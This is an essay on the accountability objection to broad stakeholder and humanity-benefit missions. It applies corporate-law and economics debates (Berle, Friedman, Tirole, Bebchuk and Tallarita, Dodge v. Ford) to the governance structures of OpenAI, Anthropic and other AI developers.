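# The accountability objection to AI developers' broad missions

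## The objection and the AI companies it is aimed at

The accountability objection is an argument against asking a company's managers to serve many groups at once. Almost any business decision helps somebody, whether workers, customers, suppliers or a town, so managers who can justify a decision by pointing to any of these groups can justify nearly anything, and no one can hold the company accountable. Investors and lawyers have long made this argument in disputes over ordinary businesses. It now also applies to OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers that have each adopted a formal mission to benefit an even broader group, humanity.

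For a smaller example of the difficulty, suppose the manager of a supermarket chain opens a store in a town too small to support one, and it loses money for three years. When the owners complain, she points to the forty jobs she brought to the town. The jobs are real, but if she had turned the site down, she could have pointed just as truthfully to the staff at the older stores, whose hours she had protected. The owners can't tell from her answer whether she judged well, because she could have defended either decision in the same way.

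The Council of Institutional Investors (2019), which represents pension funds and other large investors, put the objection most plainly on 19 August 2019: "Accountability to everyone means accountability to no one." It was replying to a statement published hours earlier by the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies. In Quartz's summary, that statement treated responsibilities to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as no less vital than the one to shareholders. The Council held that setting social goals was a job for government. Two weeks later, *Six Reasons We Don’t Trust the New “Stakeholder” Promise* (2019) attacked the chief executives' pledge more bluntly, comparing it to a shell game in which the pea is never under the shell you pick, and to shooting an arrow at a wall and then drawing the bull's-eye around it. It also questioned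 their motives, because executives had invoked other people's interests to keep their own jobs during the hostile takeovers of the 1980s.

The Council defended shareholder primacy, the view that directors should run a company for its shareholders, within the law. The Roundtable had moved, at least on paper, to stakeholder governance, the view that directors should also weigh the interests of workers, customers, communities and others the company affects. Lipton (2019), in *Stakeholder Corporate Governance Business Roundtable and Council of Institutional Investors*, defended stakeholder governance and called the Council's position misguided. He thought it a worse mistake to rely on government regulation to protect everyone but shareholders, which he expected to end in "state corporatism or socialism".

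The two sides agree more about how companies should behave than this suggests. The Council thought it critical to respect stakeholders in pursuing long-term shareholder value, but it insisted on "clear accountability to company owners". The dispute is mostly about whom managers must satisfy when the interests of owners and other stakeholders conflict.

### What it takes to hold someone to account

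Accountability means having to answer for one's conduct, and it requires four things: a standard to judge the conduct by, information about what happened, someone entitled to judge, and a sanction that the judge can impose. The supermarket's owners have the last three, since they can read the accounts, are entitled to judge the manager, and can dismiss her. But once they have agreed that the chain also exists for the sake of jobs and towns, they have no standard to judge her by. People who live beside a badly run factory may know exactly what is wrong but have no power to dismiss anyone. The later sections test each of the four parts on companies with a broad benefit mission (a stated purpose of benefiting humanity or the public at large) and on companies that put shareholders first.

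Company law gives most of these tools for accountability to shareholders. When Anthropic explained its governance in 2023, it started from the fact that only shareholders have the right to elect, remove and sue directors, and added that companies often pay directors in shares.

Directors also owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for someone else's benefit. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) illustrates it with a New York case, Meinhard v. Salmon. Meinhard and Salmon were in business together on a leased property. As the lease ran out, the landlord offered Salmon a new and more valuable deal, and he took it for himself without telling Meinhard. The court found a breach, and Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that such a duty demands "the punctilio of an honor the most sensitive", by which he meant strict and exact conduct. A duty to humanity would be harder to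 enforce, because humanity is not one identifiable person with an identifiable loss and the right to sue over it, as Meinhard was.

However, courts rarely examine how well directors looked after anyone's money. Under the business judgment rule, they do not second-guess directors who were informed, disinterested and acting in good faith. If the supermarket's board had studied the town, owned no land there and honestly expected the store to make money, a judge would let the decision stand, even in a company run strictly for its shareholders. Shareholder primacy is a clearer standard than "benefit everyone", but judges seldom enforce it against an honest mistake, so most of the pressure on directors to follow it has to come from shareholders' votes and the share price.

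### Four legal forms

Who appoints the directors, and who may sue them, depends on a company's legal form.

In an ordinary corporation, shareholders elect the directors and can remove them. Shareholders also have standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim to court. They often use it to bring a derivative suit, a lawsuit on the company's behalf, usually against its directors. A customer or neighbour can sue the company for injuring them or breaking a contract, but cannot sue its directors for running it badly.

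A nonprofit has no owners, and no one may take its profits for themselves. Its directors often choose their own successors, though some nonprofits have members who vote. Latsonas notes that neither donors nor the people a charity is meant to help can sue to have the money spent as they expected. Enforcement is largely left to the state attorney general, who has many charities to oversee.

A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Unless the charter provides otherwise, shareholders elect the directors, as in an ordinary corporation. Shareholders with a large enough holding can also sue to enforce this "balancing duty", but members of the public cannot. Latsonas thinks the Delaware attorney general could in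 principle intervene too, and notes that the Delaware courts have yet to define what the duty requires.

The purpose trust is the least familiar of the four. An ordinary trust holds property for particular people, who can take the trustees to court if they mishandle it. A purpose trust holds property for a goal, so it has no beneficiaries who can sue. It has trustees instead of directors. The trust document specifies who appoints them, and that document and state law together determine who, if anyone, may enforce the trust.

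### Five developers and their missions

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Two years later, its co-founder Sam Altman told an interviewer, "The only people we want to be accountable to is humanity as a whole" (quoted in Latsonas). The remark is a clear example of what critics of stakeholder governance object to. OpenAI still describes its mission as to "ensure artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", where artificial general intelligence means systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Its charter, a published statement of principles separate from its certificate of incorporation, includes the line "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Fortune (2023) quoted that line in the week that OpenAI's board fired Altman, to explain why the directors did not have to ask investors first. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called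 the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a PBC, OpenAI Group, which has the same mission.

Anthropic is also a PBC. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the public benefit in its certificate of incorporation as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic has also described its mission as "ensuring a safe transition through transformative AI", and in 2024 Time quoted a version about helping "people and society flourish". Of these wordings, only the certificate's is part of the directors' balancing duty. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a purpose trust with no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board.

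Anthropic's argument for this arrangement is based on externalities, the costs and benefits of a deal for people who never agreed to it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company, but members of the public have no contract with an AI developer and so cannot make it compensate them for a catastrophe. If the harms could be very large, and the law does not yet address them adequately, then directors who answer only to shareholders are accountable to the wrong people, or at least to too few. This is a serious argument for considering the interests of more people, but it leaves open how those people could make directors consider them.

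Other AI developers also describe their missions broadly. Google's long-standing mission is to organize the world's information and make it universally accessible and useful. Meta has talked about building the future of human connection and, since 2025, about bringing "personal superintelligence" to everyone. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, set out to understand the universe, an aim with no stated beneficiary. The companies differ more in their legal form and in who controls the board, shown here as of December 2026.

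| Company | Legal form | Stated beneficiary | Who picks the board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | PBC under the control of a nonprofit | All of humanity | The OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | PBC, with a purpose trust holding special shares | Humanity, over the long term | The LTBT elects four of seven directors; shareholders elect three, and the founders have 50.1% of that vote |
| Google (Alphabet) | Ordinary corporation | Anyone who needs information | Shareholders; the founders' shares carry extra votes |
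| Meta | Ordinary corporation | People in general, as users | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Ordinary corporation | None named | Shareholders; Musk holds most of the votes |

Two bodies in the table, the OpenAI Foundation and the LTBT, act as mission overseers, meaning people who are empowered to put a company's mission ahead of investors' wishes and are not chosen by those investors. Both arrangements are more complicated than the table shows. The campaign group Not For Private Gain points out that the Foundation has the sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors but shares the right to dismiss them. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign site, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Anthropic's trustees appoint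 their own successors. Anthropic's founders gained their majority of the general vote through a special share that the company's charter gave them when it sold stock to the public in November 2026, and the trust kept its majority on the board.

Accountability to shareholders is also weak at the companies without mission overseers. Landymore (2026), in *Talks Fall Apart to Merge Tesla and SpaceX*, reports that SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and that Musk holds about 80 percent of SpaceX's votes. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warned investors that his shares would let him decide the election of the entire board. Musk is also SpaceX's chief executive, so he can choose the board that oversees him. Zuckerberg is in much the same position at Meta. When the Council of Institutional Investors asked for accountability to owners, it presumably meant owners other than the manager.

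### Vague, unenforceable, shielding

People who say that a company with a broad mission answers to no one may mean any of three things. The first is that the mission is vague, so there is no way to tell whether the company has achieved it. The second is that the mission is unenforceable, because nobody who cares about it can make managers keep to it. The third is that the mission shields managers from people who could otherwise hold them to account, usually the shareholders.

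Critics have raised all three objections against AI developers, sometimes together. On vagueness, Latsonas finds it hard to see how a duty to humanity could "constrain, discipline, or bind at all". Experts interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) thought that Anthropic had left itself wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, conceded most of the point about enforcement when he told Time in 2024 that he knew of no way to sue over the mission on behalf of the public interest. He said PBC status gave the board "a flexibility, not a mandate". Anthropic's later filing describes the company as "required to balance" the three interests. The two statements are compatible because the directors must weigh the interests, but the public cannot sue them over how they do it. Israel also told Time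 that shareholders would find it harder to sue if the board put safety ahead of profit, and he presented this shielding as a merit.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. For example, the duty to drive with reasonable care is vague, yet courts enforce it every day. Vagueness is a much smaller obstacle to a vote than to a lawsuit, because some of those who hold power over directors don't need a precise test. Shareholders can vote out a board on a hunch, and the LTBT can remove directors it elected without proving anything to a judge.

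A promise can also be exact and still have nobody to enforce it. Latsonas imagines a friend who cycles the length of Japan to raise money for a library that is about to close. The purpose is clear, but if she spends the money on something else, neither the donors nor the library's readers can sue her, and enforcement depends on whether the attorney general takes an interest.

Google's old motto, "Don't Be Evil", shows that a mission can be vague and unenforceable without shielding anyone. It appeared prominently in the prospectus when the company went public in 2004, but it was not legally binding, so shareholders kept every right they would have had without it. A mission can also shield directors without being vague or unenforceable. If a company's charter committed a tenth of its profits to a named hospital and gave the hospital the right to sue for the money, the promise would be precise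 and enforceable, but a shareholder who objected would have no case against the directors for paying it.

The distinction matters because a mission that is only vague and unenforceable may be empty, but it leaves managers as answerable to their shareholders as they were before. Managers become less answerable only if they are also shielded from shareholders, so the charge that they end up answerable to no one depends on that shielding.

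Supporters of these companies want this shielding. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave ABC News the example of Musk's bid for Twitter. He said that even if the directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police the public square, refusing would have breached their fiduciary duties because he had offered so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth. A public benefit charter is meant to let a board turn down such an offer, but it would also protect directors who turned it down because they wanted to keep their jobs.

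## Why several goals can leave managers answerable to nobody

American law professors were already debating this during the Depression. In 1931 Adolf Berle of Columbia University argued in "Corporate Powers as Powers in Trust" that managers could rightly use their powers over a company only for the benefit of all its shareholders. Merrick Dodd of Harvard replied the following year that the public, and in time the law, was coming to expect a business to perform a social service as well as make a profit. He thought managers could therefore take employees, customers and the wider community into account.

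Berle replied that lawyers should not give up the duty to shareholders until someone could offer a clear and enforceable set of duties to somebody else. If they gave it up sooner, managers would keep all their power and answer to no one for how they used it. This argument did not depend on shareholders having any special merit. In 1954 Berle conceded that Dodd had won the argument, at least for the time being, but his 1932 condition is still a good test for a company with a broad benefit mission. Anyone who weakens the duty to shareholders should be able to say who will take the shareholders' place, and with what powers.

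### The executive as tax collector

The economist Milton Friedman (1970) objected on different grounds. *A Friedman doctrine*, his essay for the New York Times (also known as *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*), described an executive as an employee of the company's owners. Friedman pointed out that when an executive spends company money on a social cause, the money comes from shareholders through lower returns, customers through higher prices, or employees through lower wages. Any of them could have given to the cause themselves. If the executive spends the money differently from how they would have spent it, he is "in effect imposing taxes" and then deciding what to do with the proceeds.

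Friedman thought taxing and spending were jobs for governments, which voters can remove. Blair and Stout (2001), in *Director Accountability and the Mediating Role of the Corporate Board*, summarise his worry as one about unelected managers making decisions that nobody can challenge. This objection is about who is entitled to judge, and it would apply even if everyone could measure the good the executive did.

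Boise State University's *Duties and Stakeholder Theory*, a textbook chapter, finds two gaps in Friedman's argument. Responsible conduct may pay for itself by keeping staff loyal or attracting customers, in which case the owners lose nothing. The owners may also want the company to behave responsibly, and then a manager who does so is following their wishes. Anyone who buys shares in Anthropic can read its public benefit in the prospectus, so an investor there has little reason to complain of an unauthorised tax. The rest of Friedman's complaint is harder to answer, because executives at OpenAI and Anthropic decide what would benefit humanity, and investors' consent gives them no authority from the rest of humanity to do so.

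### Two masters, one objective

The best-known academic version of the accountability objection comes from Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel's *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (1991). They argued that a manager told to serve both the shareholders and the community is answerable to neither, because he can respond to a demand from one by appealing to the interests of the other.

Easterbrook and Fischel had another reason for wanting managers to answer only to shareholders. In a supermarket chain, the staff receive agreed wages, the suppliers the invoiced price and the bank its interest. Shareholders get whatever is left, which makes them the "residual claimants". They bear most of the marginal gain or loss from a decision, so they have the best reason to watch the managers closely. Easterbrook and Fischel expected contracts, markets and regulation to protect everyone else, and thought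 that maximising profit would help the other groups "automatically".

Kovvali and Strine argue against that expectation in *The Win-Win That Wasn't* (2023). (Strine is a former chief justice of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated.) They point out that if every group gained from the same conduct, it would not matter which group managers served. But shareholders can also gain when a company moves costs onto workers, creditors or taxpayers. And companies used their political power to weaken the outside protections Easterbrook and Fischel relied on, such as unions, minimum wages and environmental law.

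As evidence they cite estimates by Daniel Greenwald, Martin Lettau and Sydney Ludvigson of why American shares rose in value. Economic growth accounted for the entire rise between 1952 and 1988, but for only 25 percent of it between 1989 and 2017. In the later period, 44 percent came from a shift of rewards to shareholders, mostly from labour. These figures are a serious problem for the claim that profit-seeking takes care of everyone. They don't refute the remark about two masters, because managers can be fully answerable to shareholders while treating workers badly. They also don't show whether boards with wider duties would have divided the gains differently.

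In 2001 the financial economist Michael Jensen restated the remark about two masters as a point of logic. He argued that no one can maximise two things at once unless the two goals happen to coincide. A taxi driver told to arrive as early as possible and to burn as little fuel as possible can do both up to a point, by avoiding traffic jams. After that, arriving earlier takes more fuel, and she hasn't been told how much fuel a minute is worth. Jensen complained that stakeholder theorists would not say how managers should make such trade-offs, which left managers free to follow their own preferences. He did want companies to treat employees and customers well, but as a means of raising the company's long-run value.

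Jensen's logic is sound, but people sometimes conclude too much from it. If the taxi company tells the driver that a minute is worth a tenth of a litre, she still has two goals, but her employer can judge every trip because a weighted sum of two goals is a single objective. The difficulty is getting somebody other than the manager to set the weights, and measuring the quantities being weighted.

### What pay can and cannot reward

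The fullest treatment of measurement is by the French economist Jean Tirole. Tirole (2000), in *Corporate Governance*, which the journal Econometrica published a year later, started from a standard model of how pay keeps a manager honest. A project either succeeds or fails. Good behaviour makes success more likely, while bad behaviour brings the manager some private benefit, such as an easier life or a contract for a friend. The manager will behave if

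(chance of success with good behaviour − chance with bad behaviour) × reward for success ≥ private benefit.

If good behaviour raises a project's chance of success from 40 to 60 percent, and misbehaving is worth 4 to the manager, the reward for success must be at least 4 ÷ 0.2, or 20, to encourage good behaviour. This method depends on everyone being able to see whether the project succeeded. They more or less can when the goal is profit, but Tirole doubted that they could when it is the welfare of employees, suppliers or customers. Accountants do not measure that welfare, although they can count crude proxies such as layoffs. The share price reflects investors' estimate of a decision's effect on future profit, but there is no similar price for its effect on workers or suppliers, because nobody trades jobs or supply relationships on a liquid market. Tirole added that a good measure of welfare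 would make stakeholder governance unnecessary, because the company could sign contracts promising to compensate the people it harmed.

Tirole expected little from letting every affected group sue managers, because directors' duties to shareholders alone are already hard to enforce. A manager who wants to run a bigger company can defend an overpriced acquisition by saying that it saves a couple of jobs at the company he is buying. A manager can also hire his brother-in-law as a supplier and justify the choice by saying that the brother-in-law's factory is environmentally friendly.

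Paying managers for profit while only asking them to look after other goals can draw their attention away from those goals. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker with several tasks and limited attention. When the burden on the worker depends only on total attention, higher pay for one task draws attention away from the others. The harder it is to measure the neglected tasks, the weaker the case for rewarding the measurable one. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage, even when one task can be measured well and the worker would respond strongly to a reward for it.

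Their main example is the proposal to pay teachers by pupils' test scores. Teachers may well work harder at what the test covers, but they will spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and spoken English. In 1989 a geography teacher in South Carolina gave her pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. The same theory can explain why a newspaper might pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed wage. An AI developer that pays its executives in shares and also asks them to prevent accidents that may never happen has much the same problem as the schools. Investors revalue the shares every day, but there is no comparable measure of caution.

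Tirole concluded that flat pay suits a stakeholder mission best. Managers on flat pay still care about their reputations, but outsiders who don't know which of several goals a manager was pursuing can't easily judge her ability from the results. Tirole thought such "fuzzy missions", as he called them, weakened her incentives further. He made an exception for charities, which can succeed by putting idealistic people in charge, but considered it naive to expect the same of business in general.

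Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that an employer split the job, giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person, with strong incentives, and the tasks that are hard to measure to another, with weaker ones. This reasoning lends some support to Anthropic's decision to let trustees with no financial stake in the company choose most of its directors, instead of relying on executives who own shares to restrain themselves. However, the theory does not guarantee that people on flat pay will work hard at a task nobody can measure; that still depends on their idealism.

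### Three projects

A small example separates the two difficulties, weights and measurement. A company must choose one of three projects. Project A yields a profit of 10 and a public benefit of 2. Project B yields 6 and 5. Project C yields 4 and 4, plus a perk for the manager, such as a laboratory near his holiday home. The company gives profit a weight of w, between 0 and 1, and public benefit the remaining weight of 1 − w. The scores are then

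A: 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w

B: 6w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + w

C: 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4

Project A beats B when 2 + 8w is greater than 5 + w, or when w is above 3/7 (about 0.43). A manager who can choose the weight after making the decision can therefore defend either project, and this freedom troubled Easterbrook, Fischel and Jensen. He can tell shareholders who complain about B that the public matters a great deal, and tell campaigners who complain about A that a company that makes no money can't help anyone.

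No choice of weights can justify C, because B is better on both counts. As long as other people can see the true figures, even a manager who can set the weights however he likes must give up his perk and choose between the two respectable projects.

Now suppose nobody can check public benefit, and the manager says C's is 8. C's apparent score rises to 8 − 4w, which beats B's when w is below 0.6 and A's when w is below 0.5. C therefore appears to be the best of the three for every weight below 0.5.

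| Project | Profit | Public benefit | Score at w = 0.2 | Score at w = 0.4 | Score at w = 0.6 | Score at w = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 2 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 8.4 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| C, true figures | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| C, as the manager describes it | 4 | 8 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 4.8 |

Fixing the weight in advance makes the lie much harder to tell, because it has to be much larger. If the charter sets w at 0.7, A scores 7.6, and the manager would have to claim a public benefit of more than 16 for C, over four times the true figure, to make C score higher. If he can choose the weight himself, he can set it at 0.25 and claim a benefit of only 6.

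The number of goals matters less than whether managers can choose the weights and whether anyone can check the benefits. If w is zero, the company has just one goal, public benefit, but the false claim of 8 still beats B's honest 5. A pure charity can have the same problem. A delivery company that has to pay a fixed sum for every late parcel and every tonne of carbon has at least three goals, but its managers have few excuses. The damage comes from combining adjustable weights with uncheckable benefits. A public benefit corporation is exposed to both, because its balancing duty names three interests without saying how much each should count.

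### Bebchuk and Tallarita's case

*The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2021) is the most thorough recent attack on stakeholder governance. Bebchuk and Tallarita, both Harvard law scholars, say they are "friends, not foes, of stakeholder interests". They think asking corporate leaders to protect workers, consumers and the climate will fail, and they want governments to do it through labour law, consumer regulation and carbon taxes.

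Bebchuk and Tallarita distinguish two versions of stakeholder governance. In one, directors look after employees or customers because it is good for shareholders in the long run, which they regard as shareholder primacy under a new name. In the other, which they call "pluralistic", each group's welfare counts for its own sake, even at some cost to shareholders. Only the pluralistic version could change much in principle, but they say its supporters usually let corporate leaders decide which groups count as stakeholders and how to settle conflicts between them. With the three projects, this means the manager chooses whose benefits to count and how much weight to give them.

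Bebchuk and Tallarita do not think leaders would use that freedom to help other groups, because directors and chief executives have strong incentives to raise shareholder value and little incentive to treat anyone else's welfare as an end in itself. They attribute the past success of business to effective incentives for decision-makers, and see no reason to expect good results where those incentives are missing. They also cite data on company sales, in which leaders bargained well for shareholders and themselves but obtained little for other groups.

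They argue that the doctrine would nonetheless insulate leaders from shareholders. They suspect that some chief executives and their advisers support it as a defence against activist hedge funds and large institutional investors. Managers under less pressure would run companies less well, leaving less for everybody to share.

Their last argument is political. If voters and legislators believe that companies will look after stakeholders voluntarily, they will push less hard for laws requiring it. Stakeholder governance could then leave workers and consumers worse off than if nobody had promised them anything. A later section examines the evidence on whether this has happened with AI.

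The claims about incentives and insulation are in some tension. If pay and the fear of losing their jobs keep leaders so loyal to shareholders that they will do nothing for workers, it is hard to see how a change of doctrine would free them to neglect shareholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita can answer that leaders would use the extra freedom for themselves, as the manager does with project C. That is plausible, but the size of the effect then depends on how much freedom the doctrine adds, which ranges from hardly any for a statement of good intentions to a great deal for a board that shareholders cannot remove.

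### The replies

R. Edward Freeman, the philosopher and management scholar most closely associated with stakeholder theory since his book *Strategic Management* (1984), rejects the idea that managers divide a fixed sum between rival claimants. He argues that a company creates value by getting customers, suppliers, employees, investors and communities to cooperate, and that a good manager spends much of her time looking for options that suit several of them at once. In the example, she would look for a project D that yielded 9 and 6 rather than treat A and B as the only respectable choices.

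Freeman and his colleagues have also replied to the charge that stakeholder theory gives self-serving managers an excuse. Such managers are a problem under any theory, they say, and a manager with obligations to several groups has more people to answer to. Customers who feel cheated go elsewhere, and skilled staff resign, often long before shareholders notice anything wrong. Much of this is right. The supermarket manager who opened a store in too small a town could defend it by talking about jobs, but she could not persuade the town's residents to spend more. However, the argument works only for groups that can punish the company, and it doesn't settle which group's interests should come first once the search for a project D has failed.

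Blair and Stout go further and deny that shareholders are the only residual claimants. If an engineer has spent ten years learning a production system that no other company uses, she loses much of the value of that knowledge when her employer fails, and no contract protects her fully. Lenders can also be exposed, and shareholders may even profit at their expense. If a company has assets of 100 and debts of 100, its shares are worth nothing. A gamble that leaves it with either 160 or 20, at even odds, is worth only 90 on average. Shareholders would still want to take it, because they get 60 if it succeeds and lose nothing if it fails. A director who served only shareholders would therefore take the gamble and lower the company's expected value by 10.

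Blair and Stout's alternative is a board that acts as a "mediating hierarch", with final authority to balance the claims of everyone who has put something at risk in the company. No group, including shareholders, controls the board. Blair and Stout think this describes American company law better than shareholder primacy does, since the law does not require directors to follow shareholders' orders or maximise the share price. They acknowledge that this raises the question of why directors whom nobody controls would do a good job. They answer that a large body of social science has found that people can be trustworthy without the threat of punishment, given the right social signals.

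This may well be true of many directors, and it is a reason to think they can do without accountability, but it doesn't make them accountable. If such a director chooses project C, nobody affected can penalize her, so the theory relies on her not wanting to choose it.

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales keep shareholders in charge but change what managers owe them. Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn’t Maximize Only Profits* summarises their argument that companies should maximise shareholders' welfare, which differs from the market value of their shares when shareholders care about other people and the company's harm is hard to separate from its production. Suppose a factory makes an extra million by dumping waste in a river, and cleaning the river would cost five million. Friedman would advise the company to take the million and let shareholders give it to environmental causes if they wish.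 That works only if shareholders can undo the damage as cheaply as the company could have avoided it, and here they can't. Shareholders who care about the river would rather have a slightly poorer company, so Hart and Zingales suggest letting them vote on such policies.

This is perhaps the neatest reply to the problem of free weights, because managers no longer choose w. If shareholders vote for 0.4, B is the right project, and a manager who chooses A has failed by a standard he did not set. The proposal helps less with measurement, since a vote on how much the public matters won't reveal that C's benefit is 4 and not 8. It also counts only shareholders' moral views, in proportion to the shares they own. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg would set the company's weight on public benefit, because he holds most of the votes.

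The law firm Wachtell Lipton also responded to Bebchuk and Tallarita's essay, the day after an early version appeared. *Professor Bebchuk’s Errant Attack on Stakeholder Governance* (2020) noted that Bebchuk was disagreeing with BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, among others. These three are among the biggest investors, which counts against the idea that stakeholder governance is a plot against big investors. William Savitt and Aneil Kovvali gave a fuller reply in *On the Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2022). Savitt is a partner at Wachtell Lipton, which Martin Lipton co-founded, and Kovvali also wrote the critique of Easterbrook and Fischel with Strine.

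Savitt and Kovvali say that in their daily work they see business leaders forced to put share prices and quarterly earnings ahead of the health of their companies and of society. They grant that a more inclusive model will not solve all these problems. But they believe the corporation needs public legitimacy to survive, and that "doing nothing", which they take to be Bebchuk's prescription, should not be an option.

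That last charge is unfair to Bebchuk and Tallarita, who ask for a long list of new laws. It becomes much stronger when combined with Kovvali and Strine's point about lobbying. A company under heavy pressure to raise its share price has a reason to spend money to defeat those laws, so shareholder primacy may obstruct the regulation that its defenders recommend. Kovvali has also challenged what he calls the "stark choice hypothesis", the idea that reforming companies from inside hinders regulating them from outside. In *The Perils of a Stakeholderist Corporate Law Reform*, the law professors Matteo Gatti and Chrystin Ondersma reply that the two kinds of reform are compatible in principle. They fear that reformers would put internal reform first and executives would then pick the changes they liked. They add that Kovvali has not shown why a mandatory, specific and enforceable internal reform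 would be any easier to pass than regulation.

### The freedom managers already have

All these critics compare stakeholder governance with a system that, on paper, gives managers one goal and shareholders the means to enforce it. In practice, the business judgment rule makes the difference smaller. In a company run strictly for shareholders, the manager who favours project C can't mention public benefit, but he can say that the laboratory near his holiday home will produce a breakthrough in ten years and that C's profit will eventually be 12. If the directors honestly believe him, a court will leave the decision alone, as it would with the supermarket's board. He can appeal to "the long run" much as the supermarket manager appealed to "the community". Gatti and Ondersma oppose stakeholder governance, but they think the rule makes a formal switch to it largely irrelevant.

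This seems right about the courts, and it considerably weakens the objection wherever a company has changed only its stated purpose. It is less convincing about markets. A claim about profit in ten years is hard to check, but investors who doubt it can sell today. The share price then falls, which may attract a hostile bidder or lead to the manager's dismissal. Investors can later compare the claim with actual profits. There is no such test for a claim about public benefit, either at the time or afterwards.

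Tirole called the traditional shareholder view too narrow, but he was suspicious of managers who praised the stakeholder society without proposing another strong form of control to replace shareholder control. Berle had set nearly the same condition seventy years earlier. A company meets it by giving someone else the power to judge and dismiss its managers, not by adding to the list of people it cares about.

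### When the beneficiary is humanity

Most of the replies rely on people who can put pressure on the company. Customers can shop elsewhere, employees can quit, lenders can ask for better security, and shareholders can vote, sue or sell. Humanity as a whole can't do any of these things. Individual people can, but they usually act because of their own bills, jobs or savings.

This greatly weakens Freeman's point that having more stakeholders means having more people to answer to, because the extra stakeholders here have no way to demand answers. It is also a problem for the idea of the board as mediator, because Blair and Stout had in mind people who invest in a company and deal with it over many years. A board that mediates between its investors and humanity hears from the investors every week but has to imagine humanity's case for itself.

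Shareholder primacy is no better. Suppose an AI developer worth 100 can gain another 30 by releasing a system early, with a 1 percent chance of an accident that does 10,000 in damage and bankrupts it. Shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, so their expected gain is 29.7 and their expected loss is 1. The company's 100 would cover only a hundredth of the damage, leaving the public with an expected loss of 99. Directors who were fully accountable to shareholders would release the system. Anthropic's argument from externalities concerns this kind of danger, and Bebchuk and Tallarita would presumably reply that a regulator should forbid the release or make the company insure against the full damage. If no regulator does either, clear accountability to shareholders leads to an obviously bad decision.

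A mission to benefit humanity is stricter in principle than an ordinary promise to stakeholders, but this advantage disappears when anyone tries to apply it. A director whose duty is to all of humanity can't defend a decision by naming one group it helps, as the supermarket manager could by naming forty workers, because the standard is the effect on everyone. But a faster release might help patients who are ill now and harm workers who lose their jobs next year, or people not yet born. To say that it benefits humanity on the whole, someone has to decide how much each of them counts, so even a single figure for public benefit depends on weights that someone is free to choose.

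A developer that delays a system can say that it prevented a disaster, and a developer that releases one can say that it brought a cure forward by five years. These claims are hard to check because they compare what happened with something that didn't, and a prevented disaster leaves very little evidence.

A company can try to avoid this problem by replacing the broad goal with narrower promises that outsiders can check, such as publishing safety tests before each release or spending a fixed share of its computing power on safety research. That would help, but the company may neglect whatever the promises leave out, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's teachers may neglect what tests don't measure. Alternatively, it can appoint people to judge on humanity's behalf and give them power over the board, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done with their mission overseers. This is more than the Business Roundtable's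 chief executives offered in 2019, and it partly meets Berle's condition. But Berle's question then applies to the overseers, because humanity did not choose them and cannot dismiss them.

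## What disputes and data from ordinary companies show

Ordinary companies offer a century of evidence on whether managers who claim a purpose wider than profit escape shareholder control, and whether they help the people they say they serve. The evidence undercuts claims made by both critics and supporters of stakeholder governance.

### Henry Ford and Craigslist

In 1916 Henry Ford owned 58 percent of the Ford Motor Company and controlled its board. The company had just made almost $60 million in a year and held nearly $54 million in cash and bonds. Ford stopped paying special dividends, cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, and planned to spend the profits on expansion, including a plant to smelt the company's own iron. The brothers John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the company, said he told them that shareholders had already got back more than they had invested. The Dodges,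 who by then were making their own cars, sued to force the company to pay a dividend and stop the expansion.

The Michigan Supreme Court's *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919) is still one of the best-known American rulings in favour of shareholder primacy. The judges held that a business exists primarily for its shareholders' profit, and that directors may choose the means to that end but may not change it. They had no objection to a hospital for employees, but they did object to "a general purpose and plan to benefit mankind at the expense of others". A hostile shareholder might describe an AI developer's mission in similar terms.

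The Dodges won less than this language suggests. The court upheld an order to pay a dividend of about $19 million, but it let the expansion go ahead, reasoning that "judges are not business experts". Ford owned 58 percent of the shares, so he was entitled to about $11 million of the dividend. He stayed in charge, and later that year he bought out the Dodges and the other minority shareholders, which left nobody outside his family with standing to sue.

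Ford may also have had a commercial motive, although he said he wanted to do "as much good as we can, everywhere, for everybody concerned". In *Dodge v. Ford*, Roe (2021) argues that he had a good commercial reason for his plans but could not safely mention it. His company had 96 percent of the market for popular cars. To keep it, he needed a huge new factory and workers who would turn up every day and stay out of a radical union, which is one reason he had begun paying them five dollars a day in 1914. Explaining this in court would have annoyed his workers and customers and perhaps attracted the attention of the antitrust authorities. If Roe is right, Ford was already pursuing profit when the court issued the most famous ruling enforcing the shareholder standard.

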